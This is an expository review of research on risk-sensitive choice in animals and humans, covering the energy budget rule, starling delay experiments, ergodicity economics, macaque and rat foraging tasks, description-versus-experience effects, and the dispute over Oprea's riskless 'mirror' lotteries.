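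Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defended the rule in another way. They pointed out that it identifies the better option but not how much better it is, and proposed measuring the pressure on the animal by the difference in survival between the two options. The table shows this difference for the bird with ten choices, assuming it sticks to one source.

| Seeds needed | Survival with safe choices | Survival with risky choices | Difference |
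|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100% | 94.5% | 5.5 points |
| 24 | 100% | 82.8% | 17.2 points |
| 30 | 100% | 62.3% | 37.7 points |
| 36 | 0% | 37.7% | 37.7 points |
| 42 | 0% | 17.2% | 17.2 points |
| 48 | 0% | 5.5% | 5.5 points |

The choice matters most to a bird close to the threshold. A bird that needs only 18 seeds will probably survive whatever it does, and one that needs 48 will probably die. Under this gradual version of the rule, natural selection is unlikely to produce a strong preference in either bird. Lim and colleagues argue that many of the results counted against the rule may come from animals that were similarly far from the threshold.

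This defence makes the rule more realistic but also harder to refute. Lim and colleagues accept that an animal far from the threshold might avoid risk, seek it or show no preference. A negative result then counts against the rule only if the experimenter can show that the animal was close to the threshold. The gradual rule does, however, predict that preferences weaken as the budget moves away from the threshold in either direction.

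Economists often measure risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function. Houston and Rosenström argue that this measure can be used here. They also correct Lim and colleagues, who thought it useless because survival jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. That jump exists only at dusk. While the bird is still choosing, its chance of survival rises gradually with the number of seeds it has. If it needs 36 seeds and has five choices left, its best chance of survival is 22% with 12 seeds, 38% with 15, 69% with 18 and 100% with 21.

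### Two meanings of risk aversion

The bird that needs 36 seeds seeks risk in the sense used in these experiments. In everyday speech, a risk is a chance of harm, and in that sense the bird chooses the less risky option, since the safe source would certainly kill it. If it needs only 30 seeds, the option with less variance is less risky in both senses, because it is also less likely to kill the bird.

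Calling the first bird bold would therefore be a mistake, because its gambling gives no reason to expect it to feed near a hawk. Economists usually take a person's attitude to variable payoffs as given and work out what follows from it, whereas the energy budget rule derives an animal's attitude from its need to avoid starvation.

Biologists also use "risk-averse" more broadly than decision theorists do. In decision theory, a risk-averse subject prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. Biologists often also call an animal risk-averse if it chooses the less variable of two gambles, but the two definitions can conflict. Suppose one source gives four seeds with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing, while another gives two seeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise twelve. Both average three seeds, with variances of 3 and 9. A bird whose utility is the square root of the number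 of seeds has an expected utility of 1.50 from the first and 1.62 from the second. It will choose the more variable source, even though it would prefer three certain seeds to either gamble.

### Breeding, and doing well enough

Natural selection rewards breeding as well as surviving the night. Biologists call an animal's expected contribution to future generations its reproductive value, which depends on its chances of both surviving and breeding. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, survival is worth 5 and survival with immediate breeding is worth 7. Suppose a bird needs 30 seeds to survive and 36 to breed as well. A guaranteed 33 seeds is worth 5, an even chance of 30 or 36 is worth 6, and an even chance of 24 or 42 is worth 3.5. All three options average 33 seeds, but the bird should prefer the one with moderate variance.

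Hurly and Oseen found such a preference in rufous hummingbirds, and Hurly later explained it with two thresholds of this kind. An experimenter would call the bird risk-prone if its only options were the 33 seeds and the moderate gamble, but risk-averse if they were the 33 seeds and the larger gamble.

The danger of dying from disease or predators can also affect the animal's best choice, even if it is the same for every option. If the animal is only trying to avoid starvation, that danger doesn't change its best choice. But if it could also gain enough food to breed, a greater danger makes gambling more worthwhile, because an animal that may die soon has less to gain by waiting.

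People can have thresholds that have nothing to do with survival. In 1956 Herbert Simon proposed that decision-makers often satisfice, looking for an outcome that is good enough rather than the best one. The outcome that would satisfy them is their aspiration level. Bernoulli's prisoner has a clear one, because he needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. A player with ten choices left who has decided that she needs at least 36 points should gamble just as the hungry bird does, even though falling short would not harm her.

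The psychologist Sandeep Mishra has argued that risk-sensitive behaviour is a form of satisficing, and that the theory applies to wants, such as consumer purchases, as well as needs. Houston and Rosenström disagree with this reading of the biology. In most of the models, the animal is maximising its reproductive value, and it seems satisfied with "enough" only because extra food has no value at the final dusk. If the animal has several more days to survive, extra food does have value, because starting the next day with low reserves is dangerous. Gambling is also not always the best policy when reserves are low.

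### Food per minute

An animal might also care about the time its food takes. Kacelnik and Bateson describe how a bee can then seem to like risk when it is only maximising its average intake per unit of time. A bee spends longer on a flower that holds more nectar, but twice the nectar takes less than twice as long. Suppose, for illustration, that a flower with 2 microlitres takes 1.4 seconds to empty, one with 4 takes 2 seconds, an empty one takes no time, and each flight between flowers takes 2 seconds. Flowers that always hold 2 microlitres yield 0.59 microlitres per second, while flowers that hold 4 or nothing with equal chance yield 0.67. When experimenters varied the concentration of the nectar instead of its volume, which mostly avoids this problem, the bees showed no sensitivity to risk.

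With variable delays, much depends on how the animal calculates a rate. Suppose one option gives an item of food after 10 seconds, and the other gives it after 2 or 18 seconds with equal chance. In the long run, both give one item per 10 seconds of waiting. But an animal could instead work out a rate for each item as it arrives and then average those rates. An item that takes 2 seconds has a rate of 0.5 per second, and one that takes 18 has a rate of 0.056, so the variable option averages

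½ × (1/2 + 1/18) = 0.278

items per second, compared with 0.1 for the fixed one. Short delays produce very high rates, and a long delay cannot bring a rate below zero. The animal would be indifferent only if the fixed delay were 3.6 seconds, the harmonic mean of 2 and 18. It would therefore show a strong preference for variable delays without valuing variability at all.

*Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1997) compared this account with the energy budget rule. Each choice committed a starling to a chain of six food items. The six delays were all the same in the fixed option, while each was 3 or 18 seconds in the variable option. For six of the birds, short and long delays alternated, so every variable chain had a total wait of 63 seconds. For the other six, the order was partly random, and the total wait ranged from 33 to 93 seconds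 but still averaged 63. Bateson and Kacelnik then adjusted the fixed delay until each bird chose the two options about equally often.

If the starlings were gambling to survive, the alternating chain should have had no special appeal, since it offered no chance of a lucky run. They should have been indifferent between it and a fixed delay of 10.5 seconds, the ordinary average of 3 and 18. If they were instead averaging the rate of each item, they should have been indifferent at a fixed delay of 5.14 seconds, whichever variable option they had.

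In the first round of adjustment, eleven of the twelve birds settled below 10.5 seconds. The average was about 8.0 seconds for birds with the predictable chain and 5.4 for the others. So the birds tended to prefer variable delays even when they could not gain from luck, though in the main test the predictable group's difference from 10.5 seconds was only borderline significant. That group's pecking pattern showed that the birds had learned when short and long delays were due. Doubling the food, which by the researchers' estimate moved the birds from a negative to a positive budget, did not significantly change their preferences.

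Averaging each item's rate fits the birds with the unpredictable chain but doesn't explain the difference between the groups. A bird may instead measure every delay from the moment of choice and add up the resulting rates, so that early items count most. The predicted points of indifference are then 5.06 seconds for the predictable chain and 4.50 seconds for the unpredictable one. The difference is in the right direction, but the birds with the predictable chain liked it less than predicted.

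Bateson and Kacelnik suggested a simple test in which the variable chain starts with a long delay. If the delays alternate between 18 and 3 seconds, starting with 18, a bird that measures from the moment of choice should be indifferent between the variable chain and a fixed delay of about 13.2 seconds. It should therefore prefer a fixed delay of 10.5 seconds to the variable chain. The order should not affect a bird that averages the rate of each item.

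Survival may still have played a part in the evolution of these preferences. In nature, variable food is usually also unpredictable, so selection might have produced birds that respond to any variation in delay. The starlings in the experiment also got unlimited food after each session and may never have felt in danger of starving, although the energy budget did have effects in other experiments with a similar arrangement.

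### When gains and losses compound

For a person with savings, a natural quantity to maximise is the rate at which those savings grow. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet all her money on a fair coin toss that adds 50% or removes 40%. The average result is a gain of 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she typically loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

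Suppose many people each start with 1,000 kroner and play 100 rounds. Their average fortune will be about 131,500 kroner, but only because a few of them will have enormous fortunes. Half will have about 5 kroner or less, and only 14% will have more than they started with. A player who wants the highest long-run growth should maximise the average logarithm of her money, because each round multiplies her money, and multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. Here the average logarithm falls by 0.053 a round, so she should refuse to play.

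If the coin instead added 500 kroner or removed 400, regardless of how much she already had, her gains and losses would add up. Her average change per round would approach 50 kroner over time, and she should accept as long as she could cover the losses. The best utility function for growth is therefore logarithmic when gains and losses multiply and linear when they add. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which develops this theory, considers the additive case very unrealistic because it assumes that what people can gain or lose doesn't depend on what they already have.

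*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people adjust in this way. The analysis covered 18 people, who took part on two days and began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about 155 dollars. They first learned how different images changed their money. On one day each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied their money by a fixed factor. They then made 312 choices a day between gambles, each with an even chance of producing either of two images. They did not see the results, but at the end of each day the researchers applied ten of the results to the participants' money.

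In 25 of the 312 choices, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. In those choices, people chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day. The shift was in the predicted direction, but people did not show the predicted preference for the linear option on the additive day.

The researchers also fitted all the choices using a family of utility functions in which a single number measures risk aversion: 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Every participant's pair of values was closer to the predicted 0 and 1 than to any pair of equal values.

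In the 2021 journal version, Meder and colleagues make the strong claim that existing theories of decision making cannot adequately account for these changes. On either day alone, a person who maximises growth behaves exactly like one who maximises expected utility, so the evidence for growth as a currency has to come from the change between the two days. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) makes this equivalence explicit and examines whether an experiment of reasonable length could identify someone who maximises growth.

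A fixed utility for money might produce some of that change. Ten gains of 50% would turn 1,000 kroner into about 57,700, while ten gains of 500 kroner would turn it into 6,000. Compounding greatly increases the spread of possible final payments, and someone who is nearly indifferent to small risks may be cautious about large ones. The researchers checked that the variability of wealth in the learning sessions did not explain their result, but this does not fully answer the objection, which concerns the final payments. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to how payoffs accumulate, but weaker evidence that they do so to maximise growth.

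### The same monkeys in two tasks

A stable attitude to risk should show up in more than one task. Rhesus macaques had seemed unusually fond of gambling, but Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) argued in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* that the experiments encouraged it. Researchers who record from single neurons need many trials in a short time, so the monkeys make hundreds or thousands of choices a day, a few seconds apart, each for 0.1 to 0.3 millilitres of juice.

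The energy budget rule is unlikely to explain this gambling, because the monkeys are never near starvation and luck mostly evens out over so many choices. A utility function that favours large rewards doesn't seem to be enough either. In one experiment, monkeys could choose between a gamble and an option that strictly alternated between the same large and small rewards. They strongly preferred the gamble, although over time both options gave the same amounts equally often.

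Heilbronner and Hayden conclude that the uncertainty itself attracted the monkeys. A monkey that had learned the sequence might instead have avoided the alternating option whenever the small reward was due. But it would then have had the same reason to prefer a fixed medium reward, and the monkeys slightly preferred the alternating option to the fixed one.

The monkeys' preference for risk also disappeared when the researchers lengthened the time between choices from a few seconds to 90. Heilbronner and Hayden suggest that monkeys think mainly about when the next large reward will come. A monkey that gambles can expect a large reward within seconds if choices are three seconds apart, but may have to wait several minutes if they are 90 seconds apart.

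Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019), in *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, tested three monkeys in a cage about three metres across, with a juice feeder in each corner. At two feeders, the first press of a lever gave 2 millilitres and each further press gave a little less. The other two followed the same schedule, but each press randomly gave 1 millilitre more or less than scheduled. A feeder refilled when the monkey moved to another.

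All three monkeys stayed longer at the safe feeders, averaging 9.1 to 10.7 presses there and 8.2 to 9.5 at the risky ones. Two of them had earlier gambled for juice on a screen, where they took the riskier of two equally good options 67% and 66% of the time. The utility functions that the researchers fitted showed both monkeys to be risk-seeking on the screen and risk-averse in the cage.

The contrast depends on what counts as a choice. The monkeys went to safe and risky feeders equally often, so by that measure they were risk-neutral. They showed caution only in how soon they left. The tasks also differed in many ways, including the pace, the size of the rewards and how the monkeys learned the odds, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

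The monkeys' caution depended on the amount of juice. When the researchers doubled the basic rewards but still added or removed only 1 millilitre, the monkeys stayed longer at the risky feeders, though the difference was not significant for one of them. One explanation is that animals judge variation relative to the size of the reward, so a millilitre matters less when the first press gives four millilitres.

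*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (Garcia and Wikenheiser, 2025) reported something like the opposite. Four rats moved between two arenas where food arrived more slowly the longer they stayed. The risky arena delivered food half as often as the standard one, but two pellets at a time. After leaving an arena, a rat had to wait in a corridor for 5 or 30 seconds. With the short wait, rats earned about 70 pellets a session and spent less time in the risky arena than in the standard one. With the long wait, they earned about 61 and spent the same time in both.

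The rats tolerated more risk when food was scarce, which is what the energy budget rule predicts as Garcia and Wikenheiser state it, although they describe the result as contrary to the rule. The experiment is a weak test of the rule, though, because the rats got extra food each day to keep their weight steady. A search for information does not explain the result either, since it should have kept the rats in the risky arena for longer.

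The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem, because they enriched the animals' environments in different ways. The monkeys got larger rewards, which made the variation relatively smaller, while the rats got shorter waits, which reduced the time they lost by leaving.

The way an experimenter hides food can affect whether an animal gambles. Houston and Rosenström describe a study in which gorillas and orangutans chose between a certain reward and a gamble. When the gamble was a single cup that might or might not have food under it, the apes showed no preference. When the food was always under one of several cups, they preferred the gamble, although the odds were the same. An ape facing several cups may think it can find the right one, or it may just enjoy looking, and neither would show that it prefers variable amounts of food.

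### Explaining a choice or renaming it

With so many currencies available, a researcher can easily find one that fits a given choice. The researcher can propose that a player who gambled had a high aspiration level, or that a player who played safe had a low one. Neither proposal adds anything to the record of the player's choices without other evidence of what the player was aiming for.

Houston and Rosenström draw a related distinction between utility and reproductive value. Economists usually infer utility from choices, whereas reproductive value depends on survival and offspring, so it exists whether or not the animal makes any choices. If biologists show that a preference maximises reproductive value, they also have a utility function that fits it. But finding a utility function that fits an animal's choices does not show that those choices help it survive or breed.

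Mishra has complained that utility functions merely describe the data. Houston and Rosenström reply that a function fitted to one set of choices can predict others, and researchers have used such functions to predict the choices of honeybees and monkeys in new situations. The functions are therefore useful even if nobody knows why the animal has those preferences. But their predictions can be limited, as the curves fitted to the macaques' choices on the screen would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the cage.

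Although most of its predictions have failed, the energy budget rule is an explanation in the stronger sense, because it predicts a bird's choice in advance and so can be shown to be wrong. An experimenter can use the bird's size and the temperature to estimate how much energy it needs, and predict from this which option it will take.

An independent measure of a subject's utility function is no help if it measures the wrong thing. Mayack and Naug fed honeybees different amounts, recorded what proportion survived 6 or 24 hours without food, and treated the result as the bees' utility function. But a worker bee's contribution to future generations depends largely on the growth of its colony, which individual survival does not measure.

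Explanations based on a species' habitat can be weaker still. Some researchers have argued that chimpanzees prefer variable food because their food in the wild is uncertain, and others that lemurs avoid it because Madagascar is unpredictable. Houston and Rosenström accept neither argument. An unpredictable environment might favour animals that save energy or store food, but it doesn't follow that they should prefer or avoid a gamble when the alternative is a fixed reward with the same average. To predict a preference from the habitat, a researcher would first have to work out how a lucky or unlucky day affects the animal's chances of surviving and breeding there.

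## Does telling people the odds remove the problem?

A starling has to learn what each option yields, but an experimenter can tell a person the odds. Field and Bonsall concede that their argument "may have less relevance" when people know the probabilities. They are right about sampling error, because bad luck on early visits cannot mislead someone who has read the odds.

Someone who is told the odds still has to believe them, work out what the gamble is worth to her, and guess what the experimenter wants. In several experiments, people who had learned the odds thoroughly chose differently from people who had read them, so stating the odds does more than save people the trouble of learning them.

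### Rare outcomes

Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, in which people are told the options' payoffs and probabilities, from decisions from experience, in which people know the options only from their past outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues compared the two in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), using the payoffs from Barron and Erev's 400-choice experiment: 3 for certain, or 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. One group read these numbers. The other group could draw sample outcomes from each option for as long as they liked, and then made a single choice for real. Of the readers, 36% took the risky option, compared with 88% of the samplers. When the payoffs were losses, the samplers took the risky option less often than the readers did.

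*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) explains that psychologists usually attribute this to how people weight the rare outcome, here the 20% chance of nothing. People who read about a rare outcome give it more weight than its probability justifies, and people who learn about it by sampling give it less.

Small samples are an obvious reason for the second half of that pattern. People in the 2004 experiment typically drew about 15 times, roughly seven from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 58% chance of seeing the zero at most once, and would then put its frequency at one in seven or lower. This is the same as Field and Bonsall's problem, and stating the odds does solve it.

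But small samples probably do not account for the whole difference. If each sampler had chosen whichever option had the higher average in their own draws, 58% would have chosen the risky one after seven draws and 80% after a single draw, the highest figure for any number of draws up to 20. In fact, 88% of the samplers chose it, which suggests that something else also influenced their choices, such as giving extra weight to the latest draws.

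### Coloured doors

Ludvig and Spetch removed rare outcomes. Students at the University of Alberta chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always won 20 points, and another won 40 or nothing with equal chance. Two more doors offered the same amounts as losses. In separate runs, the same students chose between the words "Win 20" and a pie chart showing an even chance of 40 or 0, or between the corresponding losses. They saw each door's outcome immediately, but saw no outcomes for the described gambles until the run ended.

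The 56 students in the analysis mostly avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses when the gambles were described, as prospect theory predicts, but they did the reverse with the doors.

The students were very unlikely to have misjudged the doors through bad luck. Each student's first few visits to a risky door were fixed so that exactly half turned out well. Over the whole experiment, the risky doors gave the better outcome 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses. By the last run of doors, which supplied the data for the comparison, students picked a winning door over a losing one 97.6% of the time. The hot stove effect does not explain their choices either, because it should have turned them away from the risky door for gains, which they came to prefer.

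The students' goal is a more plausible explanation. The experimenters kept a list of high scores on a blackboard and encouraged students to beat it. Someone trying to beat a record has a reason to gamble, just like a bird that needs 36 seeds. But the list cannot explain why students avoided risk when they faced losses, and a second experiment, with 27 students, had no list. Those students learned the doors first and then made all their choices of both kinds without seeing any outcomes, so immediate wins and losses could not have put them in a more excitable mood as they chose. The two formats still produced different choices, although the preference for risky losses in the described gambles was no longer statistically significant.

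### The best and worst outcomes in the room

A later experiment suggests what the door learners were doing. In *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) gave six pigeons and 27 people closely matched tasks that both species had to learn entirely from experience. The pigeons walked into one side or the other of an arena, where coloured cues concealed cups of food, and the people clicked on doors.

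| Option | Pigeons (cups of food) | People (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low value, safe | 1 | 20 |
| Low value, risky | 0 or 2 | 0 or 40 |
| High value, safe | 3 | 60 |
| High value, risky | 2 or 4 | 40 or 80 |

By the end of training, both species avoided risk when rewards were low and leaned towards it when rewards were high. Each chose the risky option about 35 percentage points more often at the high level.

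Ludvig and colleagues propose that learners give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes they have seen in the experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives such an outcome a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The high-value risky door is then worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 points, more than the safe door's 60. The low-value risky door is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 = 16 points, less than the safe door's 20. The same weights explain the earlier experiment, where +40 was the best outcome and −40 the worst, because they make the risky door worth 24 points for gains and −24 for losses.

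The matched tasks count against some rival explanations. If subjects judged variation relative to the size of the reward, their preferences should have been weaker at the high level, where the standard deviation was a third of the mean instead of equal to it, but they were not. The energy budget rule cannot explain the difference either, because a pigeon faced both kinds of choice in the same session, with the same reserves. A particular aversion to getting nothing also fails to explain it, since that would not make anyone lean towards the high-value gamble, and people in earlier work showed the same pattern when every payoff was raised so that none was zero.

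It remains unclear whether people give extreme outcomes extra weight because of what they believe or what they prefer. People remember extreme outcomes better than other outcomes, and people with a stronger memory bias also show a stronger risk preference. They may therefore believe that the 80 came up more often than it did, in which case telling them the odds would correct a mistake. Or they may know the odds and care more about the extremes. In either case, the experimenter has calculated the value of each pair of options separately, while the subject has judged the options against everything else on offer.

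*Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, by Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024), found that this dependence on context is widespread. The study tested 561 people in countries including the United States, Japan, Morocco and India. Participants learned the value of eight icons, always shown in the same four pairs. In two pairs, each icon gave either 10 points or nothing, and one gave points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the other two pairs, the icons gave 1 point or nothing with the same probabilities.

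The researchers then rearranged the icons into new pairs. An icon that pays 10 points a quarter of the time is worth 2.5 points on average, and one that pays 1 point three quarters of the time is worth 0.75. But the first had been the worse icon in its old pair and the second had been the better icon in a different pair, so a learner who had judged each icon against its partner might prefer the second. Context affected the learners' choices in all 11 countries, and sometimes led them to earn fewer points.

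An experimenter who saw only those choices could mistake them for caution, because the inferior icon pays more reliably. So Anlló and colleagues also gave participants the same choices as lotteries with stated odds. The risk aversion they measured there did not explain the errors in the learned choices. This risk aversion also differed significantly between countries, while the effect of context was much the same everywhere. Choices with stated odds therefore seem to measure something different from learned choices, and it depends more on where people live.

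Some of the difference between cautious people and gambling animals may come from the difference between these two formats. According to Ludvig and colleagues, when Hayden and Platt gave people many trials in a task modelled on the monkey experiments, the people were no longer consistently averse to risk and showed the same win-stay, lose-shift pattern as the monkeys.

### Rolling the dice for practice

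A person who has read the odds may still not know what it is like to live with them. Some economists think people discover their preferences through practice. If so, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question about risk would be poor evidence of what they want.

Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested this on 97 economics students in Bari. The students made a risky choice, played 24 unpaid rounds in which they rolled a twenty-sided die and wrote down what they would have won, and then made the same choice again. The experimenters picked the gamble in half of the practice rounds, and the students picked it in the rest.

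The study compared four ways of measuring risk attitudes. In two of them, the student picks one gamble from a short menu of even-odds gambles. The six-gamble menu runs from a certain 28 units of experimental money to an equal chance of 2 or 66. The other two are price lists with 10 or 20 rows. In each row, the student chooses between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the probabilities change from row to row. A student who chooses the safer lottery in more rows counts as more averse to risk.

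| Method | Students | Riskier after practice | Safer after practice | Unchanged | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of five gambles | 47 | 16 | 7 | 24 | 0.37 |
| Menu of six gambles | 41 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 0.34 |
| List of 10 rows | 42 | 10 | 5 | 27 | 0.69 |
| List of 20 rows | 39 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 0.73 |

The rank correlation measures how far the students kept their order from most to least cautious, with 1 meaning that nobody changed places. Across all four methods, half of the students' choices changed after practice. Caferra and colleagues compared each student's two choices and found no systematic shift for three of the methods and a borderline shift towards risk for the five-gamble menu (p = 0.051).

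The paper also reports significant movement in both directions for several methods, but this is weak evidence because the tests only compare the share of students who moved in a given direction with one half. Ten students out of 41 is significantly less than half, but that shows only that most students did not become bolder. It is also unclear whether the price lists produced larger changes, as the abstract claims. Two thirds of the students changed their answer on the 20-row list, but such a long list offers many ways to change by a single row, and both lists preserved the students' order much better than the menus did.

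The experiment had no group that answered twice without practising, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Lucky or unlucky rolls did not predict who changed, which suggests that the students were not revising their beliefs about the dice. On the price lists, students who made more mistakes in recording the practice rounds ended up choosing more safely, although ten mistakes went with less than one extra safe choice. A quarter of the students completed only one of their two tasks correctly, so for them at least, part of what the experimenter would record as a risk attitude may have been trouble with the form.

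### Knowing that you will see the result

Other researchers have left the odds on the screen throughout and varied only whether people saw the outcome of each choice. In a series of seven experiments, people chose between a sure amount and a gamble, facing the same choice ten times in each block. They took the gamble more often in the blocks that showed them the outcomes.

Two findings count against the natural explanation that people learned from the results even though they had been told the odds. When the instructions at the start of a block said that results would follow, people were already more willing to gamble on their first choice, before they had seen any results. Showing results also did not lead people to choose the option with the higher expected value more often.

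Curiosity may explain part of this. Someone who takes the sure amount never finds out how the gamble would have ended, so a curious person has to gamble. But the effect persisted when people saw the gamble's result whether or not they took it, so curiosity can't be the only cause. The effect was also larger when the gamble was more likely to pay. The researchers think that people were trying to avoid regret. If a gamble pays nine times out of ten, someone who refuses it and sees the result will usually wish she had accepted. A reanalysis of earlier data from 446 people found the same pattern. Showing the results raised the share of risky choices by 15 percentage points when the gamble was likely to pay, and lowered it by 5 points when it was unlikely to.

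People in these experiments knew the odds but did not always act as if they believed them. They repeated a risky choice 69% of the time after the gamble had paid nothing, and 62% of the time after it had paid. A person learning from results would repeat it more often after a win. This pattern looks like the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a win makes another win less likely. People who are told that a gamble pays half the time may still have their own idea of the order in which wins and losses will come.

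### Lotteries without risk

Even someone who fully accepts the odds has to use them to work out what a gamble is worth, which takes some effort. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked how much of what economists call risk preference comes from that effort.

His participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what was inside. Under what Oprea calls the mirror rule, the experimenter would open all 100 boxes, add up the money and divide by 100, so the participant would receive exactly $22.50. The tasks look almost identical and require the same information, but the mirror involves no risk, so anyone who understands it and values it at $19 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

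Each participant valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with the two groups in random order. To value each one, they worked down a list that offered a slightly larger sure amount in each row, and marked the first row where they preferred the money. The main version had 184 participants. The whole dataset has 673, including people in variants with easier arithmetic, higher pay or another way of asking for values.

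Oprea chose lotteries that usually produce the fourfold pattern. People tend to overvalue a small chance of a gain and undervalue a large chance of one, and their attitudes to risk reverse for losses. Prospect theory attributes this to people giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Other tasks tested for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. For instance, a participant might choose between nothing and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. Refusing that lottery looks like loss aversion, but its mirror pays a certain $1, so refusing the mirror means giving up $1.

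Oprea found the fourfold pattern in the mirrors too, at roughly the same strength. He also found loss aversion in them, although nobody could lose. The participants who deviated most from the expected value in the mirrors also tended to deviate most in the lotteries. He concludes that much of the behaviour behind theories of risk preference consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

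This would be a serious problem for the standard reading of described choices. A subject who puts a low price on the lottery with 90 full boxes might want the highest average payoff, know the odds exactly, and still fail to combine the odds and payoffs correctly. Her low price would therefore not show that she dislikes variance, or even that she weighs probabilities strangely.

### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

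Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three quarters of his participants had made at least one error on the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Their data were very noisy, and they violated dominance, for example by putting a higher value on a set that was plainly worse, 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies. According to Banki and colleagues, these participants also caused the similarity between lotteries and mirrors, perhaps because they mistook mirrors for lotteries. Among the quarter who had made no errors, the median participant valued the mirrors at or close to their actual payout, but still showed the usual pattern in the lotteries.

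Oprea answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants were corrected as they went, and their error rate fell sharply, so an early mistake does not show that someone was still confused when the experiment began. He also objected to using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of the mirrors still deviated from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task that measures the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. About three quarters of all deviations went in that direction, for both mirrors and lotteries. The correlation between the two kinds of deviation also held in this group, and Oprea pointed out that Banki and colleagues did not address it.

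The mean and the median can differ without either being wrong. Suppose that nine people in ten correctly value the mirror with 10 full boxes at $2.50, and the tenth picks an amount between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's mean rises to $3.50 while its median stays at $2.50. With 90 full boxes, the mean falls from $22.50 to $21.50. The means then show the pattern that prospect theory describes for gains, although nobody in the group has a bias towards it. This happens because guesses have more room to be too high when the true value is low, and too low when it is high.

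For the same reason, the direction of the errors is weak evidence of a systematic bias. Oprea used gains lotteries with 10, 25, 75 and 90 full boxes, and across the four, guesses of this sort would fall on the side prospect theory predicts 82.5% of the time. Guessing could also produce the correlation, since a person who answers carelessly in one half of the experiment will probably do so in the other. Oprea could reply that people guess because the task is hard, which is close to what he means by complexity. Other economists analysed a million decisions and found that more complex lotteries made choices much noisier, and that this noise can look like risk aversion.

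The evidence from careful participants limits Oprea's conclusion. If the typical person who understood the instructions valued mirrors correctly but lotteries incorrectly, difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain that person's lottery choices. Oprea himself says that people value mirrors and lotteries correctly at different rates. Another critic accepts that riskless amounts can produce the same pattern, and says researchers have known this for decades, but sees no reason why it should count against the pattern in risky choices.

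Part of the dispute is about what Oprea claimed. Data Colada, a blog that publicised the criticism, presented him as arguing that prospect theory explains these patterns incorrectly. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied rejecting the theory. He regards it as a description of behaviour whose causes have always been open to debate.

Both Oprea's account and his critics' make it harder to infer people's tastes from their choices. Oprea argues that people who understood the odds often failed to use them properly, while his critics argue that many had not understood what they were choosing between. Ordinary lotteries probably confuse fewer people than the unfamiliar mirrors did, but on either account, showing clear numbers on the screen did not guarantee that subject and experimenter saw the same options.

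### Guessing what the experimenter wants

A person in a laboratory also knows that she is in an experiment. The psychiatrist Martin Orne examined the effects of this knowledge in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). He asked some acquaintances to do him a favour and other people to take part in an experiment, then told both groups to do five push-ups. Those doing him a favour asked why, while those in the experiment asked where to do them.

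Orne had trouble finding a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants 2,000 sheets of addition problems and told them to keep working until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, people had to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still continued for hours. When he asked them afterwards, many said they had decided the task must be a test of endurance.

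Orne argued that people behave like this because they want to be useful to science and so try to work out what the study is about. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics, which include the instructions, the procedure, and anything they have heard about the research. In a risk experiment, a participant might decide that the researchers are looking for boldness, or that a sensible person ought to switch near the middle of a price list. Her choices would then serve a goal unrelated to the payoffs.

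In *Experimental Practices in Economics* (2001), Hertwig and Ortmann compared how psychologists and economists run experiments. Economists usually give participants a full written account of their role, let them repeat the task, pay them based on performance, and never deceive them. Hertwig and Ortmann thought that psychologists often left people to guess what was required, and that different guesses could produce different results.

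The ban on deception matters particularly when the experimenter states the odds. Participants who have heard that psychologists mislead people may doubt that the coin is fair, and if they do, their probabilities still differ from the experimenter's. Pay gives people a reason to take the choice seriously, but it doesn't determine their attitude to risk, so participants who are unsure what they prefer can still choose what they think the researcher expects.

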